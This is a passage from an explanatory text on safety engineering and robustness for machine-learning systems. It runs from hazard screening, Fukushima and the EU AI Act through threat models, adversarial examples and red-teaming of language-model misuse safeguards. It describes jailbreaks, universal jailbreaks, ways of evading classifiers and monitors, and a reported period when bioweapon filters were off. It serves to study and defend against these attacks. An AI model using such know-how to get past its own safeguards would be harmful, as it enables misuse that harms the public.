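Here too, engineers settle for a probability. Among the inputs that satisfy A, the share that also satisfies G must meet an acceptance criterion. This share depends on where the engineers set the boundary of the domain. Suppose a car meets 1,000 pedestrians, 950 in clear air and 50 in fog, and fails once in clear air and nine times in fog. It succeeds in 99.0% of cases. If the engineers exclude fog from the domain, the success rate rises to 949 out of 950, or 99.9%, without any change to the software.

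This restriction is honest if the car really does stay out of fog. Burton expects that many applications will need a similar restriction to have a convincing safety argument. Even inside the boundary, the figure is approximate because nobody knows exactly how often each condition occurs. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) go further in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, saying that it is impossible to validate a complete operational design domain for software that works on sensor data.

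### Screening one condition

Once the engineers have a condition and a domain, they estimate how often the condition will lead to harm. Take a sudden bank of dense fog just before a crossing. Suppose that a car runs into one once in 10,000 hours of driving, that the braking system then fails one time in 100, and that a failure injures someone one time in ten, since the crossing is usually empty or the driver brakes. The rate of harm is

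10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour

Suppose also that the target for this condition is 10⁻⁸ per hour. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 500 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁷ means five injuries a year, while the target allows one every two years. The target depends on how severe the harm is. If the harm were a scratched bumper, the engineers could allow a far higher rate, and 10⁻⁷ would be acceptable.

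The engineers now have four choices:

| Choice | Assumption | Injuries an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withstand the fog | Better sensors cut the failure probability to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Detect it and stop | The car recognises 95% of fog banks in time | 5 × 10⁻⁹, plus any harm from stopping |
| Exclude it from the domain | Forecasts keep the car away from 80% of fog banks | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Accept the risk | Nothing changes | 10⁻⁷ |

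Better sensors only just meet the target, so a small error in any of the three estimates would put the car over it.

The engineers must also count the injuries caused by stopping when the car detects fog, since a car that halts on a road may get hit from behind. If one stop in 10,000 injures someone, the stops in fog add 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁸ injuries an hour, which brings the total to roughly 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, over the target. False alarms are worse, because one needless stop in every 1,000 hours adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour, as many as the fog caused before the car could detect it.

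Ferreira and colleagues explain why false alarms are hard to avoid. They survey safety monitors, simple components that check a safety property while the system runs and take corrective action. A monitor for a factory robot can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest object a laser detects, and stop the robot if necessary. A car can't use the same rule, because it has to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal doesn't distinguish the two. A car that stopped for everything would hardly be usable. A camera could tell pedestrians and vehicles apart, but only with the kind of machine-learning software that the monitor is meant to check.

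Excluding fog does not meet the target because forecasts miss a fifth of the fog banks, and it can even increase injuries. If the engineers stop training and testing for fog because it is officially excluded, the failure probability might rise from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹. The fog banks that forecasts miss would then cause 2 × 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour, twice the original figure.

Accepting the risk leaves the car's injury rate at ten times the target, and somebody would have to justify that. Engineers routinely accept the risk from rarer conditions. Most would accept a fog bank that turned up once in a million hours, because it would cause only 10⁻⁹ injuries an hour. They can also combine measures. Forecasts that avoid 80% of the fog banks and a monitor that recognises 95% of the rest would reduce the rate to 10⁻⁹, before counting the harm from stops, provided that the fog banks the forecasts miss are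 no harder to recognise than the others.

How engineers choose to handle a hazard affects which perturbations are relevant. If they design a car to withstand fog or to stop for it, the car must remain safe in fog, and testers should test it there. If they exclude fog from the car's operating conditions, the main thing to test is whether the car stays out of it. If they accept the risk, the car doesn't have to pass a test in fog.

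This kind of screening can also miss the combined risk of many conditions. A hundred conditions that each just meet a target of 10⁻⁸ injuries an hour together cause 10⁻⁶, so the target for each condition has to be a share of a total. The calculation is also of little use if an attacker can produce the condition at will, because the 10⁻⁴ then no longer describes how often it happens.

### Foreseeable conditions and competent drivers

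For many conditions nobody has figures good enough to multiply. Engineers then fall back on rules about which conditions count.

Under the international standard ISO 21448, engineers consider what is reasonably foreseeable. Older standards for vehicle electronics deal with malfunctions, such as a broken part or a software bug. As Burton explains, ISO 21448 deals with the risk that remains when nothing has malfunctioned, because the system isn't good enough for some situation or because people misuse it in ways the maker could reasonably foresee. For example, a working camera may be unable to see a pedestrian against the low sun. The sun is a "triggering condition", which exposes a weakness in the system. A driver who reads messages because the car brakes by itself is misusing the system in a foreseeable way.

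This rule is fair to manufacturers, who can't guard against things nobody could have expected, and to everybody else, since manufacturers choose the design and know how people behave. The difficulty is deciding whose foresight counts. People correct typing mistakes every day, yet the makers of the Therac-25 did not plan for an operator doing so. The rule must therefore refer to what a diligent analyst would have foreseen, and somebody has to decide how much diligence is enough.

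Another rule compares the system with a competent human. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a model of a competent and careful driver to determine which collisions a car must avoid when another vehicle cuts in. The argument is that the public already bears the risk from human drivers, so a machine that replaces them should at least not increase it.

A standard based on human drivers can be too lenient. Suppose a competent driver needs 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the same rate as the car in the earlier example. From 15 m/s, the driver stops in 15 × 1.2 + 18.75 = 36.75 m, and the car in 26.25 m. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, the car can stop in time but the driver can't, so the human standard alone would allow the car to hit a pedestrian it could have avoided.

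The same standard requires a system to handle what people find easy. A competent driver doesn't mistake a flooded road for a wet one, or lose sight of a pedestrian because of a printed patch on a wall. The patch is therefore a relevant perturbation under this standard, although the textbook chapter *Safety* would leave it to security. The standard can't settle whether altered pixels are relevant, since no driver sees the road through the car's camera.

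### The nuclear design basis and Fukushima Daiichi

Nuclear engineers use a design basis, a set of events that the plant must withstand with its safety functions intact. They design as if every event in the set will happen. Western European regulators have agreed that the chance of a natural hazard worse than the design event should be no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 0.4% over a plant's life of 40 years. This target is strict because a single failure can force a whole region to evacuate. It is also hard to apply because records don't go back 10,000 years.

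The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had a design basis that was too narrow. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the plant's seawalls were meant to stop a tsunami of up to 5.5 m. On 11 March 2011, about 40 minutes after a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, a first wave of 4–5 m arrived and the walls held. About ten minutes later, a second wave reached 14–15 m. *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, a survey by the plant's operator, TEPCO, found that the water had stood 4–5 m deep around most of the seaward side of the main buildings.

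The flood disabled several of the plant's layers of protection at once. The earthquake had already cut the power lines to the site, and the emergency diesel generators had started as intended. Then the water wrecked the pumps that cooled most of the generators and soaked electrical equipment on the lower floors. Only one of the 13 generators kept running, an air-cooled one in a separate building on higher ground. Two other air-cooled generators seem to have stayed dry, but their switchgear was in a basement that flooded. The plant could also run for eight hours on batteries, but the flood disabled them in three of the six units within about 15 minutes. The cores of three reactors melted.

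Two generators that each fail one time in 100 will fail together one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If one flood can reach both, the chance that they fail together is the chance of the flood. An engineer who screens "loss of mains power", "loss of generators" and "loss of batteries" separately could find each one tolerable.

The designers had relied mainly on historical records of Japanese earthquakes and tsunamis. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although earthquakes at least that large had struck Chile, Alaska and Sumatra in the previous 51 years.

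TEPCO had in fact calculated flood levels close to those of 2011. It did so in a trial calculation using a newer model of where earthquakes could start, which a government research body had published in 2002. The company had also raised its tsunami estimates using a method that Japanese experts agreed on, and had made some improvements. But further studies were still under way when the tsunami came, and the company had not added any protection based on the trial result. Synolakis and Kânoğlu, in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, also judge that the planners had grossly underestimated the earthquake.

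Whether a 14 m wave was "reasonably foreseeable" depends on how the phrase is read. The wave was arguably not foreseeable if the phrase covers only what most experts in the country accept, but it was foreseeable if the phrase covers what a careful operator could find out with the latest science. The second reading is surely better for a nuclear plant, because if the operator waits a decade for consensus, the plant is exposed to the hazard for that decade.

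### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts a similar judgement into law. Article 15 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. It requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Cars are mostly outside Article 15 because the Act leaves vehicles to their own approval rules.

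Its fourth paragraph, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those caused by contact with people or other systems. The permitted means include backup and fail-safe plans. The fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, requires systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting a vulnerability. The attacks it mentions include inputs designed to make a model go wrong and tampering with training data. For software that plans radiotherapy from scans, the robustness paragraph covers a scan blurred by the patient's movement, while the cybersecurity paragraph covers one that somebody has doctored.

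*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds several ambiguities in this text. "Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" are different standards. A provider whose system meets a target of 10⁻⁸ has arguably reached an appropriate level, but the second phrase might require another tenfold improvement if one is technically possible. The Act's risk management rules allow some residual risk, which favours the milder reading.

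"Consistently" is also unclear. It might mean that accuracy must not decline over the years, or that it must not differ between hospitals. The two meanings would need quite different shift tests. The extent of the "lifecycle" is uncertain too.

Another ambiguity is that the duty applies to the system, while the passage about deceptive inputs refers to the model inside it. If the model misreads a doctored scan and a separate check catches the mistake before treatment, the system has arguably done its job, though a test of the model alone would record a failure. Nolte and colleagues also question what "model flaws" means, since the Article lists them alongside attacks without defining them. They raise the role of organisational measures too. The paragraph on robustness mentions these measures, whereas the one on cybersecurity refers to technical solutions, so it may be unclear whether training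 hospital staff to spot odd scans would count.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't list the conditions a system must withstand or set a failure rate. Those details should come from harmonised standards, and a provider who follows one is legally presumed to have complied. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

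Partly for that reason, the EU has postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of the standards. A maker of radiotherapy software may therefore have to show an appropriate level of robustness in 2028 with no official account of what that means. Systems on the market by then generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

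### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to all these methods is that they cover only what somebody thought of. A screening can't include a condition that isn't on the list, and leaving the condition out makes the total look better. To address this, engineers using ISO 21448 sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and try to reduce the group that is hazardous and unknown. But Burton warns that tests of the whole system give only limited assurance about that group, because the surroundings are complex and machine-learning models can fail in irregular ways. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) add in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data, more than written instructions, determine what such a model does. An engineer therefore can't find a forgotten case by reading the code.

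One response is to build in a margin. At Fukushima, both the earthquake and the tsunami significantly exceeded what the designers had assumed, but the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety features. Japanese engineers had designed conservatively for earthquakes but had left no comparable margin for floods. The Onagawa plant, on higher ground further up the coast, survived a tsunami of about the same height.

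A safety margin protects against a more severe version of a condition engineers planned for, but not against one they overlooked. Stronger walls at Fukushima would not have kept out the tsunami, and a braking system designed to stop metres short of a pedestrian will still fail if it misclassifies a person in a carnival costume as a parade float. Backups of different kinds protect against more unexpected conditions because a single cause may not disable all of them. The one generator that survived at Fukushima differed from most of the others in its cooling, its building and its height above the sea.

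Software can also detect unfamiliar inputs and respond by handing over control or stopping. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a model trained to label street scenes using a dataset with no category for dogs. The model cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road, but a monitor might at least flag the input as unusual. They caution, however, that unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and familiar ones dangerous. A monitor that responds to novelty would stop for a harmless new billboard and might not stop when the model mislabels an ordinary scene.

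Field monitoring means watching the system after release and correcting it. Suppose nobody had thought of the fog bank before release. In the fleet of 100,000 cars, it would cause about 50 failures a year, five of which would injure someone. If the manufacturer investigates the first failure, there is a nine in ten chance that nobody was hurt. Waymo's recall went roughly this way, since the robotaxi that drove into the flood was empty. But monitoring only works if the manufacturer learns that a failure happened. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back, the failure may leave no trace, and US regulators suspect that Tesla's software sometimes failed to detect that the car's own cameras were impaired.

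The method suits large fleets whose accidents are small. A nuclear plant may never have a minor tsunami to learn from, so its operators need to study other plants and new research, and act on what they find. The IAEA criticised Japan's lack of a requirement to reassess such hazards regularly. The EU's AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, though Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers no longer have to follow an official template for their monitoring plans.

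Staged release limits the damage while this learning goes on. The company starts with a few cars and adds more if nothing goes wrong. The fog bank shows how much a given stage can reveal, again at 500 hours per car:

| Cars in the first year | Fog banks met | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of at least one injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.5% |
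| 10,000 | 500 | 5 | 99% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 50 | nearly 100% | 99% |

A pilot of 100 cars would very probably finish its year without a failure in fog, and the company would learn nothing about the problem. With 10,000 cars, the company would almost certainly discover the problem, but at a substantial risk of hurting someone first. These figures also apply only if the pilot cars drive where the later ones will. A pilot in a desert city would encounter almost no fog banks, however many cars it used.

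## Threat models: which attacks count

A car maker can estimate how often its cars will meet fog and decide how much effort to put into handling it. It can't estimate how often they will meet a printed patch on a wall, because that depends on what people choose to do. For attacks, security analysts use a threat model, which states an attacker's goals, knowledge, access, permitted actions and budget.

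### When someone selects the condition

Suppose a combination of colours on a poster makes a car's detector miss pedestrians, and a car encounters it by chance once in a billion hours of driving. The fleet of 100,000 cars from the fog example would encounter it about once in 20 years, and engineers who screened it the way they screen fog would probably accept the risk. Then somebody discovers the combination, prints it and hangs it beside a crossing that 200 of these cars pass every day. The fleet now encounters it 73,000 times a year. The original estimate was correct for chance encounters, but it doesn't cover posters that someone puts up deliberately.

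What matters instead is whether anyone wants to do this, whether they can, and what it would cost them. As a rough rule, an attack is worth trying if

q × G > C

where q is the chance of success, G is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost, including the risk of getting caught. An attack that satisfies this condition may still never happen if the attacker has a cheaper way to get the same result.

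Frequency still matters somewhat, because analysts have to guess how many people will attempt an attack. But that number depends on the defence, since more people will attack a system once they hear of a weakness. The frequency of a natural hazard such as fog doesn't depend on how well cars handle it.

### The parts of a threat model

The *goal* is the outcome the attacker wants. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes targeted attacks, which need one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong answer. A robustness score that ignores the goal counts all errors equally. Misreading a stop sign as a "give way" sign would then count as much as misreading it as a speed limit, although only the second error is likely to send a car through a junction at full speed.

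The attacker's *knowledge* ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model, to black-box, where they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. If a robustness claim doesn't specify what the attacker knows, it may hold only while the model's details stay secret. The 6.67% success rate against commercial cars, for example, applies to attackers who designed their patterns without seeing the cars' software, and it could quickly become outdated if that software leaked.

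*Access* means the routes by which an attacker can reach the system. Anyone can put a patch on a wall, but altering the pixels in a camera frame requires a way into the car's computer. If a claim doesn't specify the route, it may be true for the route the testers tried and false for another.

The *permitted actions* are the changes the attacker can make, and they define the perturbation set. Unless they are specified, nobody can say what would count as a counterexample to a claim of robustness to attack.

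The *budget* covers time, money and the number of tries. A success rate per try is little evidence of whether an attacker will eventually succeed unless the claim also specifies a maximum number of tries.

Gilmer and colleagues also consider who moves first. If attackers do, the defender can collect their inputs and train a new model on them, but if the defender does, attackers can study the finished system and search for its mistakes. A filter that blocks last month's spam may therefore still fail against spammers who have studied it.

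### How much freedom attackers have

Gilmer and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain and Princeton, sorted attackers by what they may submit to a model:

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody could notice | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
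| Non-suspicious input | Any input that seems genuine to people nearby | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a required payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Research on defences at the time concentrated on something close to the first row. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only within a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed mathematical distance of the original. Many of these papers presented the work as a matter of security and assumed that attackers have to be stealthy. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers face that constraint and did not find a convincing example.

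A pirate who streams a boxing match has to fool software that looks for copies, but the viewers want to see the match and will put up with obvious cropping. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. A person may review the photograph of a speeding car, so a driver who wants to avoid fines would do better to make the number plate unreadable to everyone than to make one that only software misreads.

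The best-known example was a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could just knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that should have a sign never had one. A car must therefore cope with missing stop signs even if nobody attacks it, and a car that can do so would probably cope with the altered sign too. The pixel attack on the braking car is a weak example for a similar reason, since somebody who can rewrite every frame inside the car's computer could presumably blank out the picture or interfere with the brakes directly.

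Stealth is useful to an attacker because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may last longer before anyone removes it, whereas a passer-by will soon report a fallen sign. Gilmer and colleagues accept this, but they treat stealth as a preference. An attacker who can't make an invisible change will try a visible one, so a defence that stops only invisible changes leaves the attacker with other options.

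Gilmer and colleagues also tested a well-regarded defence for a program that reads handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it under the norm-ball rules, but this test required only that a person could still read the digit. One kind of visible change defeated the defence every time. Another, which needed no knowledge of the model, typically caused an error within about six tries. The defence's designers had never claimed that it would withstand such changes, so the result doesn't refute their claims. But a website that used it to keep out prohibited pictures would have had very little protection.

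In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed made this attack easier by increasing the model's error rate on unaltered images. They conclude that a defence that increases these errors should count as less secure unless its designers can justify the trade-off.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He thought the number of errors a model makes matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and reuse them against other models. A model with few errors may be easy to attack if they are all in predictable places. He also thought designers should estimate how often attackers will be present, since "never" is usually too optimistic and "always" too pessimistic. In a comparison reproduced in the paper,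 one hardened image classifier was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### Whether the model itself must be robust

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, conclude that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. They first point out that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. The robust model is also usually less accurate, because the training discards weak patterns that help with normal inputs but are easy to exploit.

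They then ask when the loss of accuracy is worth it. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as it does on anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models do equally well when

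A × p = z

With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs from attackers, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. Including the extra cost of training would raise the required accuracy further.

If a successful attack does ten times the damage of an ordinary mistake, the same comparison favours a robust model with an accuracy of only about 86%. Raff and colleagues agree that the damage can differ by orders of magnitude. A bank can often recover a loan that it approved by mistake, but not money that a fraudster has already moved to an uncooperative country. Raff and colleagues' case for most companies therefore depends on p being very small.

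Raff and colleagues argue that an attacker with complete knowledge of a model has usually broken into the company already and has easier ways to do harm. For example, somebody who could secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could alter the written record instead. Attacks work much less well with partial knowledge: in one realistic evaluation they succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% with full knowledge. Raff and colleagues consider tampering with training data unrealistic against a typical company, and they think existing privacy techniques can largely handle attempts to extract data from a model. This leaves deceptive inputs from attackers with limited knowledge as the realistic threat. Their ratings of how realistic each attack is are their own judgements, not measured rates.

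They then argue that companies can often stop the remaining attacks more cheaply outside the model. A company can require a payment card before it answers queries, add simple handwritten rules, or replace the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. It can also have experts check a random sample of predictions to get an upper bound on p. If they check 300 and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that p is below 1%, provided that the experts would recognise an attack.

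One case study by Raff and colleagues describes a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to impersonate other people, and took $77 million. The researchers recommend that people register in person and receive a cryptographic key to prove who they are, rather than making the face recogniser more robust.

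They also describe a case where robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies. Researchers took apart an antivirus product, learned what its model classified as harmless, and used that to disguise malware. The maker could hardly stop people from taking the product apart, since it sold it to the public.

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other high-reward targets, and for successful companies whose models are used in other companies' products. They also expect other companies to need robust models eventually, because as ordinary security improves, deceiving the model will become the easiest attack left. Their reasoning about the antivirus product seems to apply to cars as well, since anyone can buy a car and analyze its software at leisure.

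Two things weaken the general argument. The formula treats p as fixed, but attackers respond to weakness, so an undefended model's p may be low only until somebody publishes a way to fool it. The eight case studies come from published incidents and research, so they can't include attacks that nobody noticed.

### Attackers who adapt

A company that accepts this advice still needs to test its defences against attackers, including those outside its threat model. For instance, a payment-card check won't stop someone with a stolen card. The history of image classifiers suggests that defenders judge their own defences poorly.

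Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, described that history to AI alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. In roughly ten years, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on deceptive inputs to image classifiers, and he had spent much of his time showing that published defences did not work. One example was a defence from a leading security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images and, in its designers' own test, even more accurate under attack. When Carlini changed one character of the test code, the accuracy under attack fell to 5%. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that three follow-up papers had found to be weaker than reported.

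When a defence looks stronger than it is, a common cause is that its designers tested it only against attacks that existed before it. Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares this to changing the shift in a cipher that moves every letter by a fixed number of places. The old method of reading the messages fails, so the defender can report that the attack no longer works, but the attacker only has to use the new shift. Carlini therefore advises researchers to finish specifying a defence and then try hard to evade it, using everything they know about it.

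Engineers can also use a test of this sort to learn about accidents. Carlini argues that if a determined adversary can't make a system fail, random events won't either, because the adversary could have chosen the same conditions. The argument assumes that the adversary is allowed to create those conditions. An attacker who may only alter pixels slightly can't produce fog, so a car that resists every such attack may still fail in fog. The argument also assumes that the testers are good at attacking, which the record of published defences gives some reason to doubt.

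Carlini doesn't conclude that everyone should aim for worst-case robustness. On a standard image benchmark, accuracy under attack rose for a while and then levelled off, and he suspects that defending against an attacker who knows everything about the model and controls every pixel may be too hard. He advised his listeners to choose problems they can solve without solving this one first. Raff and colleagues take a similar view, and also prefer to change the system so that less depends on the model.

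### One success in a thousand tries

A 1-in-1,000 chance of failure may well be acceptable for a condition that a car rarely meets, but an attacker can keep trying and, as with faking a traffic sign, needs only one success. If each try independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.001, this is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 tries, the defender would have to reduce q to about 1 in 100,000. The formula also applies to a thousand people who try once each, if any of them would share a successful method with the rest.

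Real attempts are seldom independent. Repeating an input achieves nothing if the system always responds to it the same way, so the formula can overstate the danger. It can also understate the danger, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure.

Defenders can limit the number of tries as well as the success rate per try. Suppose that after each failed try there is a 5% chance that the system detects the attack and permanently closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding drops from 63% to about 2%, although the model is no harder to fool. With ten accounts the chance rises to about 18%, so the protection depends largely on how hard it is to open a new account. A test that reported only the success rate per try would give the same result with and without the bans.

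### Misuse of language models

Developers of language models have to decide which attackers their misuse safeguards should withstand. These safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running classifiers, separate programs that block harmful questions and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, and says it is also valuable to name the threat actors and assumptions. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, as in a hazard analysis, the company first identifies catastrophic outcomes and then, with the help of experts, the threat scenarios that could lead to them.

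A developer may not need safeguards against a harm that the model can't help cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore treats lack of capability as a separate kind of safety argument. Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to show that its mitigations keep threat actors from using that capability.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes the attacker as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. To represent such novices, the developer hires a red team to attack the system. The red team's members should be more competent on average than the novices, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums for success.

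The evaluation measures effort. For each member of the red team, the developer records how many harmful requests the person got the model to fulfil and how much time it took to evade the safeguards. If the deployed system would have banned the person's account, the developer adds the time needed to get a new one. The developer then estimates how far this extra work would put off real attackers, using the equation

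p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time spent on evasion. The function p_pre gives the chance of causing the harm after a given time without safeguards, and p_post gives the chance with them.

Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and asks for ten a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. If 40% of attempts last at least 20 days but only 5% last at least 80, the safeguards cut the number of attempts that get this far by seven-eighths. This calculation assumes that the safeguards hinder an attacker only by slowing them down. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

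A novice who can't find jailbreaks may still be able to use one that someone else publishes or sells. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks, and they continue the evaluation after release. They also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, which works on any question. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would have enough time. If the same jailbreak let people cause the harm in a few days, a one-month response would be too slow.

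The number of successes an attacker needs affects which jailbreaks matter. An attacker who needs 60 good answers and gets one for every 1,000 tries would need about 60,000 tries. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because the attacker has to find it only once. Making many requests also gives the defender more chances to notice. A monitor that catches 5% of harmful requests has a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 60, but it would miss a single request 95% of the time. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

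Anthropic drew the line in a similar place when it introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and do not aim to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal. They also do not aim to keep people from getting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. A tester who extracted that formula would have jailbroken the model without showing that the safeguards had failed at their purpose. This reasoning is persuasive if making a weapon takes many separate pieces of advice, but not if a few answers would be enough. Anthropic's *Fable Safeguards Jailbreak Framework* says there is also no standard way to report how serious a jailbreak is, and proposes one for discussion.

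Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) specifies two classes of attacker for chemical and biological weapons. The first is individuals or small groups with limited resources, paired with known kinds of weapon. The second is moderately resourced attackers, such as teams with expert support, paired with new kinds that could be far more destructive. Anthropic relied on classifiers, searches for universal jailbreaks and vetting of users with exemptions to protect against the first class. For the second, it mainly monitored what its models could do, because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered by the report, could not yet give such attackers meaningful help. Anthropic has to reconsider that judgment for each new model.

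A threat model can describe the attacker carefully and still miss a place where the safeguards don't run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later report in which the company disclosed such a gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable class of attacker. All of these people could have misused the models, though the figures don't show how many did. A red team that tested only the public product could have reported excellent results throughout those eleven months without finding the gap.

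Developers can also compare their assumptions with the attackers they catch. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, and politically motivated individuals. The AI Security Institute has experts simulate criminals in its tests.

Classifying attackers by skill may be becoming less useful, because a model can supply some of the skill. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. For biology, the US radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic said it had aimed older models' safeguards mostly at novices, because those models were too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. If a new model could help such a user, a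 red team of well-paid novices would no longer be an adequate test.

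## Small input changes and the norm ball

Gilmer and colleagues found no real attacker who has to stay inside a norm ball, but researchers still use norm balls to define robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines an adversarial example as a misclassified input within a fixed distance of a given input.

### Local robustness

A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if

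f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between two inputs and ε is the radius of the ball. In the four-part definition of Freiesleben and Grote, the target is the classifier's answer, the domain is the ball, and the tolerance is zero.

For images, d usually comes from one of three norms. Take a greyscale image whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
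- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ is the largest difference in any single pixel.

Tiny changes can alter an answer because they add up. Suppose a classifier scores an image by multiplying each of its 784 pixels by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 and adding the results. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others. If no pixel is already at its limit, this moves the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.14.

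### Why the definition became standard

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues) calls norms a natural starting point, although it proposes a replacement. A norm requires no knowledge of the task and is easy to compute. It is also precise, so researchers who use the same norm and radius can compare their results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers on this basis.

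The ball also makes it easy to search for bad inputs. In the usual method, the attacker starts at a random point in the ball and works out, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the classifier's error. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in that direction, moves the image back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. With L∞, moving it back means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value.

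Developers can run the same search during training and teach the classifier the right answer for whatever it finds. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective as

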